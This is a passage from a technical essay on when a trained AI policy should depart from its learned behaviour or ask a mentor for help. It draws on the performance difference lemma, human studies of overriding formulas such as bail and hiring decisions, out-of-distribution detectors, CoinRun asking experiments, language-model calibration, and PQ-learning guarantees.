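The symbol *d*_π̃ is the distribution of states that the departing policy visits, with later visits counting for less. The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns an average per step into a total. Each advantage is the expected reward for a step plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. The lemma holds because the values of all the intermediate states cancel when the discounted advantages are added up along a path. This leaves the return of the departing policy minus the value of the starting state under the trained policy.

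The average is over the states that the *departing* policy visits, which may be states the trained policy never reached. In an invented example, the coffee robot's expected return is 6 if it reaches straight for a mug. It could instead move its arm behind the vase, from where the trained policy would achieve 8, so this move has an advantage of 2. But if the departing policy keeps control and then lifts the mug over the vase, the expected return falls to 3, so the second move has an advantage of 3 − 8 = −5. Ignoring discounting, the advantages total 2 − 5 = −3, so the two departures lower the expected return from 6 to 3. Handing control back to the trained policy after the first move would have raised it to 8.

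A robot that checked advantages only in states the trained policy normally visits would have counted the 2 and missed the −5. *Muesli* (2021) splits the lemma in the same way, into the average advantage over the old policy's states and a correction for the change in how often the policy visits each state. It warns that performance can fall if the new policy more often visits a state it has not been trained in. Kakade and Langford call the underlying problem a "measure mismatch".

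The problem remains if the two policies swap roles. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a form of the calculation that averages over states familiar to the trained policy, but the value of each action then assumes that the departing policy will continue. The robot would have to know, while its arm was still in front of the vase, how well its plan would work behind the vase.

Small errors in these estimates can add up. Suppose that an agent replaces the trained action everywhere with whatever looks best, using values that are wrong by at most ε in any state. Kakade and Langford cite a guarantee that its performance will fall by no more than

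2γε / (1 − γ)

If values range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the value could fall by up to 0.18 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 1.98, which is more than the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a worst case and most agents would presumably do better, but it explains why many methods limit how far a new policy may move from the old one.

### Irreparable losses and delay

Recoverability affects the calculation by changing the value of the states that follow a mistake. At γ = 0.99, a mistake that lowers reward by 1 in every step from now on reduces the discounted total by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If someone repairs the damage after five steps, the reduction is about 4.9.

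In the third row of the table, asking is not worthwhile because its loss of 0.2 exceeds the expected loss of 0.185 from carrying on after an alarm. If one in a hundred failures in unfamiliar situations were irreparable, with a loss of 100, the expected loss from carrying on would rise to about 0.33, and the agent should ask.

The risk of an irreparable loss can also be a reason not to depart. In the first row, asking incurs a loss of 0.1 and is worthwhile. Suppose the agent instead investigated by nudging an object, and the nudge had a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss of 100. That risk would add 0.1 to the average loss, bringing it to 0.2, and departing would no longer be worthwhile. The agent may therefore be right to ask about a fragile object but not to experiment on it, even though both would provide the missing information.

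The result also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the same permanent damage counts as a loss of 10 instead of 100. The expected loss from carrying on in the third row is then 0.199, slightly less than the 0.2 lost by asking, so asking is not worthwhile. A designer who chose γ to make training faster could therefore decide, without meaning to, that the agent should not ask about irreparable damage.

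Delay reduces the value of departing. Suppose a task is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that the only drawback of asking is the wait for the mentor's reply. With the detector in the first row, carrying on after an alarm is worth 1 − 0.185 = 0.815 on average. At γ = 0.99, asking is worth 0.99^k if the reply takes *k* steps, so asking is better for waits of up to 20 steps. At γ = 0.9, it is better only if the reply comes after a single step. The situation may also change during the wait. If one reply in ten is out of date and leads to failure, the effect is about the same as having a mentor who is wrong one time in ten.

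An answer that remains useful has the opposite effect. In the third row, asking about an object incurs a loss of 0.2 and carrying on has an expected loss of 0.185, so carrying on is better for one encounter. Over two encounters with the same object, carrying on has an expected loss of 0.37, while a robot that asks once and remembers the answer loses 0.2. This requires the answer to stay true and the robot to recognize the object. An irregular environment removes this benefit, and a calculation for one decision omits it.

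### What an agent can estimate

The formulas hold in any environment, but an agent must estimate their inputs. The loss from asking or waiting is usually the easiest to estimate, because it depends mostly on the mentor. The agent can measure the false-alarm rate *w* by running the detector on familiar situations, which are plentiful. That estimate stays valid only if future familiar situations resemble past ones, so it depends on stable cues. Estimating *p* also requires stability, because a count of past unfamiliar situations is a poor guide to the future if their frequency keeps changing.

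Estimating *r* and the trained action's failure rate is much harder in unfamiliar situations, because the training data contain none. Designers can hold some situations back from training and test on those, but the results apply to new situations only if the environment is smooth and they are close enough to the test cases.

Advantages are hardest to estimate where mistakes cannot be undone, because the agent cannot try one action and then go back to try another. Kakade and Langford assume that their agent can restart from states its designer chooses, and contrast this with "irreversible" experience, in which it must follow a single path. A simulator can provide restarts, but only for situations somebody knew how to simulate.

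Rare losses are also likely to be missing from the agent's own records. In the example with irreparable failures, one would occur about once in 8,300 situations if the agent never departed. After a thousand situations, the agent has an 89% chance of having had none. It would then estimate the average loss from a failure as 1, although the true average in unfamiliar situations is 1.99, and would wrongly decline to ask when the loss from asking is 0.2.

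Regularity does not guarantee good estimates. Kakade and Langford describe a perfectly regular chain of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, an agent choosing at random would need about 10^15 steps to first reach the goal, and until then it could not learn from experience which way to go.

However, the agent may not need good estimates. In the first row of the table, asking would still pay if only 0.7% of situations were unfamiliar instead of 2%, if the trained action failed in only 26% of unfamiliar situations, or if the detector caught only 25% of them. Each true value could be less than half the estimate without changing the decision, provided the other estimates were right. But several smaller errors together could change it. With 1% unfamiliar situations, a 40% failure rate and a detector that caught half of them, the required ratio would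 be 16.5 and the actual ratio only 10.

When even rough estimates are impossible, a designer can sometimes use bounds. If the loss from stopping is never more than 0.1 and the trained action has an expected loss of at least 0.2, stopping is better whatever the exact figures are. The designer still has to know that both bounds hold in the new environment.

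## What happens when people override rules and formulas

An agent can rarely measure how well its departures from learned behaviour work in unfamiliar situations, but researchers have measured what happens when people override a formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when overriding is justified. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula because its inputs don't include broken legs.

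A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive, but most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. If the observer also overrode the formula whenever the man looked tired, the extra mistakes could easily outweigh the gain from catching the occasional broken leg.

Meehl's 1954 review, as Kahneman and Klein recount, covered about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also report a later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Mechanical prediction did better in 63 of them and clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions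 by mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most stringent sample.

These reviews compare formulas with people. They don't test formulas that people sometimes override, so they leave open whether a few well-chosen exceptions would help. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout limit their summary of this research to predictions "based on the same evidence", and the observer who knows about the broken leg has more evidence than the formula. But Meehl's clinicians also had more evidence than the formula, so extra information is not enough by itself.

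### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled experts, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must provide valid cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues they had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a formula fitted to adult patients would have weighted them in the wrong direction.

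Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's finding that experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. A firefighter in a burning skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged doesn't meet the second. There may be signs that the building is about to collapse, but the firefighter has had no opportunity to learn them. A trained policy in an unfamiliar situation has often had no opportunity to learn the relevant signs either.

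People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, which must have strengthened his false belief that he could detect the disease early.

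The physician's confidence would not have helped detect the problem. Kahneman and Klein conclude that correct and faulty intuitions feel the same. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people very confident. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and he still felt sure he could tell who would do well after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

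Experts are better at noticing that a situation is unusual than at judging whether their own intuitions are reliable. Some physicians, for example, recognize that a case fits no familiar category and then search deliberately for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein explain that an anomaly is a broken pattern in the outside world, whereas judging an intuition requires knowing where it came from. For people, at least, this is a reason to override a habit when the case is unfamiliar rather than when the habitual answer feels doubtful.

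### Why consistency helps when cues are weak

In a study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model applied its clinician's own weights the same way every time, without adding any information. Kahneman and Klein see no plausible explanation for the models' success except that human judgements are noisy.

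Suppose a cue predicts which of two outcomes will occur and is right 60% of the time, so a rule that always follows it is also right 60% of the time. A person who follows the cue in 80% of cases and goes against it at random in the rest is right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the person loses two fifths of the cue's advantage over guessing.

People are less tempted to override a strong cue. If it is right 95% of the time, they soon learn to follow it. A cue that is right 60% of the time fails in two cases out of five even when people use it perfectly, and anyone who looks for reasons behind those failures will find false ones. Statistical analysis is also more likely to discover a weak cue.

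Kahneman and Klein therefore attribute the results in Grove's meta-analysis to noisy environments rather than to stupidity. They also expect algorithms to outperform people in highly predictable settings such as airport trains, where people err mainly through occasional lapses of attention. Overriding a rule may thus be a bad idea in regular environments too.

### Overrides by bail judges

Field studies address the question more directly, because they examine people who see a rule's advice and may reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants before trial while minimizing misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age, criminal record and current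 charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the misconduct rate among defendants of a judge who releases nearly everyone should be close to the rate if all defendants were released. By extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, the researchers estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

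Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The algorithm was only a little better than chance. If the judges had released exactly the defendants it recommended, about 13.8% would have committed misconduct, compared with 14.7% if they had released everyone. This looks like an environment with weak cues, where Kahneman and Klein expect human judgement to fail.

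Yet 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. Luck is unlikely to explain the differences between judges, because performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Angelova and colleagues also built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the algorithm's inputs, much as Goldberg had modelled clinicians. The less skilled judges did worse than this model, but the more skilled judges did better, which suggests that they had useful information the algorithm lacked.

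In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant faced charges for a serious violent offence. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers counted a judge as highly skilled if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. The highly skilled group therefore probably included many judges who did not beat the algorithm.

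The judges also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A judge may find out about wrongly releasing someone, but never about wrongly detaining someone. Hogarth's personnel manager likewise couldn't find out which candidates had been wrongly rejected.

### Overrides in hiring and retail

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service work and had introduced a job test. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but the 445 managers could hire whom they liked. A manager made an exception by hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Workers hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher stayed for 6–7% less time. Length of stay mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

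Data on hourly output from six of the firms gave no evidence that managers were making exceptions to hire workers who would leave sooner but work faster. To check whether the green applicants had instead been unusually weak that month, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Passed-over yellows and greens stayed roughly 12% and 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them.

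The study has two weaknesses. Nobody randomly assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, and the data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been made after every green applicant turned down an offer. The result held when the researchers looked only at applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, where it is less likely that every green applicant refused.

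A retailer of car parts used a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, based on sales histories, local car registrations, the weather and other data. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the products. In a randomized test, the retailer honoured these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall.

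According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the buyers' overrides made new products over 23% more profitable during the 12-month trial. The university is Kushwaha's employer. The overall result of overriding was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline. The tool had no sales history for a new part, but the buyers could ask the original manufacturers how it was selling. Those manufacturers supplied both the retailer and the dealerships, where owners get replacement parts while their cars are under warranty. Interviews confirmed that buyers and manufacturers had such conversations all the time.

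### When people fail to override

People can also follow a rule when they should not. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing algorithms that nobody supervised. One offered a textbook for $23 million. Another priced thousands of products at £0.01, and many small vendors lost up to £100,000. Anyone who had looked at these prices could have stopped the sales without knowing the right price.

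Having a person review a tool's advice may not be enough, however. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. The paper reports that after the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override its advice to detain, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse the officers' decisions to release. Advice can also change a decision without adding information. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because a recommendation makes the consequences of some decisions less serious for the judge.

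Kahneman and Klein accept that an algorithm needs human supervision in case changing conditions make it obsolete. But they warn that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so the supervisor may miss the change.

### Whose evidence has to be regular

The new car parts case suggests that whether departing from a rule helps depends on something other than how regular the environment is. The other results appear to support the claim that departures help only in regular environments, since people who depart from a rule when cues are weak usually make things worse.

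Suppose a rule predicts one of two outcomes and is right with probability *q*, and an observer sometimes has evidence against its prediction. With equal gains and losses, Heiner's condition for overriding the rule becomes

r/w > q / (1 − q)

where *r* is how often the evidence turns up when the rule is wrong, and *w* how often it does when the rule is right. If the rule is right 90% of the time, the evidence must be more than nine times as common when the rule is wrong. If the rule is right 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5 is enough. If the rule has no relevant data and is right half the time, any ratio above 1 will do. A broken leg meets even the strictest of these standards, because a man who has just broken his leg almost never goes to the cinema.

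Overriding a rule is therefore easier to justify when the rule's inputs don't reliably predict the outcome. But the ratio still has to exceed 1, so the *observer's* evidence must reliably predict it. The car-parts buyers apparently had such evidence about new products, while most of the bail judges lacked it or used it badly.

A defender of the claim could fairly reply that the market for new car parts was regular, since suppliers knew things that predicted sales. But that makes the claim much less useful as advice. To decide whether an agent should depart from its learned behaviour, a designer has to check who else has evidence and how good it is, as well as how predictable the environment is from the agent's own inputs.

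The retail result has another possible explanation. Every override kept a product that the tool recommended removing. If new products should generally stay on the shelf longer, a fixed rule never to remove them early might have earned just as much, without any help from suppliers. The interviews make the supplier explanation plausible, but the trial did not test it against this alternative. If the alternative is right, overriding the tool helped because its advice on new products was poor and a simple fallback was better.

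### From people to trained policies

These results apply to AI policies only by analogy, and the analogy can support two different conclusions. If the trained policy is like the formula, the evidence counts against departing from it often. But a trained policy also resembles an expert's intuition, because it responds quickly to patterns it learned from experience. In that case, the formula corresponds to an explicit calculation or a fixed rule, and the same evidence supports following that instead of the policy where cues are weak.

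Neither comparison fits well. Designers can make a policy always choose the same action for the same input, so it need not have the noise that Goldberg's models removed. Most of the formulas in the human studies dealt with cases much like the ones used to design them, whereas a policy in an unfamiliar situation may have no relevant experience. Among the field results, only those for new car parts clearly resemble that situation.

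People who successfully overrode rules or formulas seem to have had a separate source of information, whereas an agent's rule for departing from its policy often uses the same inputs as the policy. An agent comes closest to these successful cases when it asks a mentor, who may know something the agent cannot observe.

However, some human mistakes have causes that an automatic departure rule would not share. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. Elections would not influence a fixed detector, so the losses from human overrides may exaggerate what an agent would lose by departing equally often.

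Finally, the human studies mostly concern people replacing one prediction with another, and some of their mistakes can be undone, as when a retailer restocks a part it wrongly removed. These studies therefore offer little evidence about an agent that stops because its trained action might do irreparable damage.

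## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

An automatic departure rule needs something it can measure before the agent acts. Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts are better at noticing an unusual case than at judging their own intuitions. Some detectors for trained policies measure how confident the policy's output is, and others measure how unusual the situation is by its distance from the training data. Both kinds compute a score, and the agent departs when the score crosses a threshold. Designers usually set the threshold using familiar situations, for example so that only 1% of them trigger a departure.

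### What the detectors compute

The simplest detector uses the policy's highest output probability. A policy network gives each action *a* a raw score *z_a*, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b)

The agent departs from its learned behaviour if the largest action probability is too low. This test requires no extra training, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 1 and 1 give the first action a probability of 96%, and so do logits of 1, −3 and −3, although each logit is 4 lower. Some detectors therefore use the largest logit instead. Neither test helps if the policy is confidently wrong.

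An ensemble is a set of networks that designers train separately, often on different random samples of the same data. The score is the variance of their *M* predictions *ŷ_m* around the average prediction *ȳ*:

score = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ŷ_m − ȳ‖²

The networks learn similar answers where training data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, training does not ensure that their outputs agree, but they may still agree because similar networks tend to generalise in similar ways. Disagreement can therefore vanish while uncertainty stays constant, as in Young's case.

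Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. If designers leave it on during use, they can run the same input many times and measure how much the outputs vary. But every run uses the same learned weights, so if the network never learned to represent an object, switching off some units won't reveal the object. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used this variation to decide when a policy should consult a small language model in FrozenLake, a simple grid game. This didn't improve performance in familiar tasks, but the combined system earned a reward of 0.95 in transfer tasks. That result depends on the quality of the language model's advice as well as on the detector.

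Other detectors measure distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance compares a situation's features *x* with their training average μ, allowing for how the features vary together, which the covariance matrix Σ describes:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A situation where both are one unit above average scores about 1. If one is one unit above average and the other is one unit below, the score is 20, because that combination is rare even though each value is ordinary on its own.

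The formula works best when familiar situations form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If a car trained only at noon and at midnight, dusk could lie near the average and be scored as familiar. Kernel density estimation handles separate clouds by placing a small bump on each training example and adding up the bumps, but it works poorly when there are many features. Deep SVDD trains a network to pack familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere, and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. All these methods depend on which features they are given. A small object barely changes the distance between raw images, and the policy's internal representation may leave it out.

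Random network distillation uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on training situations. The second network's error is the unfamiliarity score, which should be larger in situations unlike those in training. However, if the random network computes something simple, the second may copy it well in unfamiliar situations too. Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, found this in a version of the video game Breakout. They trained a policy on a black background and then lightened the background, but the standard scores changed clearly only once the shift was severe.

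Selby and Staley made the random network harder to copy by passing its output through sin(β*x*), where a larger β makes the output vary faster. They also tracked the average score over time instead of reacting to single frames. With a suitable β, their rule would have switched off the policy by time step 50 on a background only slightly lighter than black. A designer who doesn't know what shift to expect may find it hard to choose β.

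A detector can also predict the next state from the current state and action, then compare the prediction with what happens. This can reveal a change in dynamics that no single observation shows, such as a heavier object, but only after the agent has acted.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults introduced into LunarLander, a game in which the policy fires engines to land a spacecraft. The paper measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random step after the fault higher than a random step from the same part of a fault-free flight. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

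The best detector for noisy sensors scored 0.999. The best for delayed observations scored only 0.697, because each delayed reading was an ordinary reading from a few steps earlier. The hardest fault to detect changed the dynamics only when the main engine fired, and the best detector for it scored 0.636. Averaged over all nine faults, next-state prediction scored 0.874, kernel density 0.730, ensemble disagreement 0.720 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. These rankings come from one policy in one game, but they show that a detector's success with one kind of shift is a poor predictor of its success with another.

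### Unfamiliar situations and failures

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would not identify failures perfectly, because a policy may succeed in a new situation or fail in a familiar one.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured the difference with a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up a box and move it to a goal. They changed one feature of the task at a time and ran 100 episodes for each change. They also counted dangerous drops, in which the box fell to the floor or more than 10 cm onto the table. The last column of the table gives the share of dangerous drops for which a next-state predictor raised the alarm in time.

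| Change | Tasks completed | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Drops that stopping could have prevented | Timely alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 29% |
| Box twice as large | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% |

If the arm had stopped whenever the box started near the table's edge, it would have given up 89 successes to avoid 11 failures. Completing the task also did not always mean doing it safely, since at least 12 episodes with the heavy box included both a dangerous drop and a completed task.

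The three detectors that Haider and colleagues tested did well by the usual measure, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 each for telling steps in the altered tasks from steps in the original one. But an alarm is useful only if it comes early enough to act on, so the researchers replayed each episode to find the last step at which stopping the arm would still have prevented the drop. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came before that step.

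By this standard, the detectors caught 52–65% of the dangerous cases on average and had false-positive rates of 81–85%. In Heiner's terms, even the best detector had an *r*/*w* of only 0.65/0.81, or about 0.8. Within the altered tasks, an alarm was therefore no evidence that a preventable drop was coming. Stopping at an alarm might still have been worthwhile with the large box, because about half of those episodes had a drop that stopping could have prevented. In that case, knowing that the task had changed would be enough to justify caution.

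Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. The detectors' thresholds let 99% of familiar steps pass, but if the errors at different steps were independent, an episode of 50 familiar steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

CoinRun is a harder test because the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, running to the right-hand wall even when the coin is elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues gave such an agent a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. At each step, a departure rule determined whether to use the first agent's own action or request a single action from the mentor.

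The right penalty for a request depends on the application, so the researchers didn't subtract one from the return. They plotted average return against the share of steps at which the agent asked, which let them compare rules under which the agent asked equally often. They ran each rule on 1,000 levels.

Five rules used the agent's output, such as its highest probability or highest logit, to decide when to ask. All five did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin. Deep SVDD did clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation, but only slightly better with raw images. Neither version beat a random rule that asked with a fixed probability at every step, and the output-based rules did significantly worse than the random rule.

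To see how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two departure rules directly on the test levels, which designers usually cannot do. Both did far better than the other rules. One used the game image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used the first agent's internal representation and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. A departure rule could therefore succeed without a representation of the coin by using another cue that was reliable in those levels.

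Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment, but the mentor now took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help, according to Plaut, one of the researchers. Ensembles and SVDD did not beat the random baseline, which decided only at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple rules did best: asking when the highest output probability is low, and asking with a fixed probability at every step.

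Trinh and colleagues used the second of these as their random baseline, so it was hard to beat in both studies. Output probability looks better in the later study partly because the baseline is different. The new form of help may also matter, because if the agent asks at the wall, a mentor who keeps control can go back for the coin, whereas one who supplies a single action can't.

If an agent asks with a fixed probability at every step, the chance that it has asked grows as the level goes on, just as an imitator's chance of having made an error does. At 0.2% per step, an agent that happens to run into the coin at step 50 has a 10% chance of having asked by then. If it misses the coin and waits at the wall until the level ends at step 1,000, the chance is 86%. Most requests therefore occur in levels that are going badly, even though the rule doesn't use the image.

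This works because reaching the wall is harmless, so a late request can still lead the agent to the coin. If the wall killed the character at step 60, the agent would have asked in only 11% of those levels before the character died, hardly more often than in the levels that were going well. Plaut acknowledges this limitation and proposes testing a version of the game in which achieving the wrong goal is fatal. A timing rule can work without recognizing anything unfamiliar, but only if mistakes are recoverable and slow progress is a sign of failure.

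### What a language model's probabilities reveal

A language model also produces softmax probabilities, one for each possible next piece of text. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether these probabilities indicate when an answer is wrong. They gave 14 chat models (15 in Plaut's later summary) multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose.

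The chat models were consistently overconfident, and more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be due to chance. Plaut reports that base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, are well calibrated.

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help separate correct answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 90% to all its correct answers and 80% to all its wrong ones, its probabilities are misleading, but a threshold of 85% separates them perfectly. The researchers measured this separation with AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer has a higher probability than a wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, reached 85.5%, while Falcon 7B, the least accurate, reached 51.8%, barely better than guessing. AUROC and accuracy had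 a correlation of 0.83 across the models. There were exceptions, such as SOLAR 10.7B, which answered 67% of questions correctly but had an AUROC of only 59.9%.

Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1 in one version and −2 in another. Using 20 labelled questions to choose a probability threshold improved the scores substantially. This avoids the problem poor calibration creates for Chow's rule, because the threshold comes from observed results instead of the model's stated confidence. But it requires some labelled questions, and a threshold that suits one kind of question may not suit another. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

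Tasks with many steps are harder partly because small error rates add up. An agent may also be justifiably confident in every step and still solve the wrong problem because the request was ambiguous.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they need it in database and software tasks. Its Ask-F1 score combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that were useful) with recall (the share of the missing information it asked for). After training on 120 tasks with a reward based on this score, agents improved on both counts in 30 new tasks per field and also completed more tasks. Agents trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. *HiL-Bench* presents this as evidence of a general skill, but both fields involve code and the same way of asking a human, so the skill may not extend to very different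 situations.

### What a detector can guarantee

Good results on known shifts don't guarantee that a detector will work on a new one. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study whether any guarantee is possible. A problem is PAC learnable if enough data will, with high probability, bring the learner close to the best achievable result.

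Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings. One obstacle is that a familiar and an unfamiliar situation can produce exactly the same observation, in which case no detector can classify both correctly. The household's invisible switch to decaffeinated coffee is an example.

Fang and colleagues also note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. Roughly, this standard allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case, instead of requiring one amount to suffice for all cases. A designer who doesn't know which case applies may therefore not know whether there is enough data.

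Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, took a different approach. Their learner doesn't have to identify every unfamiliar input, but it must make few errors on the inputs it chooses to classify. The training inputs come from a distribution *P* and the test inputs from any other distribution *Q*. The learner succeeds at what they call PQ learning if

Pr[rejection rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

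Here ε is the allowed total of the two rates, and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. Rejected inputs do not count as errors. Limiting rejections on *P* rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier on labelled examples. It then looks for an alternative classifier that agrees with the first on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled test inputs. It rejects any input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such alternatives.

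Rejectron deliberately looks for a rule that disagrees with the learned one. In CoinRun, a similar search could find the conflict between "go to the coin" and "go right" even though most of the picture looks familiar, provided both rules were among the candidates and the input showed the coin. An ordinary ensemble could miss the conflict because its members might all learn to go right.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

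- The correct label for each input stays the same between training and use.
- The true labelling rule belongs to a known family with a bounded VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways the family can label a set of points.
- The learner can examine a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject.
- It is allowed to abstain.

The first assumption is a strong form of stable cues, but the second doesn't require smoothness. For example, a rule that labels every number between 3 and 7 positive and all others negative jumps at both ends, so it violates any Lipschitz condition. Yet such intervals form a simple family with a VC dimension of 2. Recoverability isn't necessary either if rejecting an input is safe and the learner can tolerate the small remaining error rate.

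The guarantee can require a lot of data and many rejections. With *n* training examples and a VC dimension of *d*, the error bound shrinks roughly as √(*d*/*n*), so halving it takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many when training and test inputs come from the same distribution. If the best rule in the family has an error rate of η, no learner can guarantee a total below the order of √η. An unavoidable error rate of 1% could therefore mean a total of around 10%.

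The learner's rejection rate on new inputs is at most its rejection rate on familiar ones plus the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the learner rejects 2% of familiar inputs and the distance is 0.3, it rejects at most 32% of new ones. If the distributions don't overlap, then under this bound it could reject every new input.

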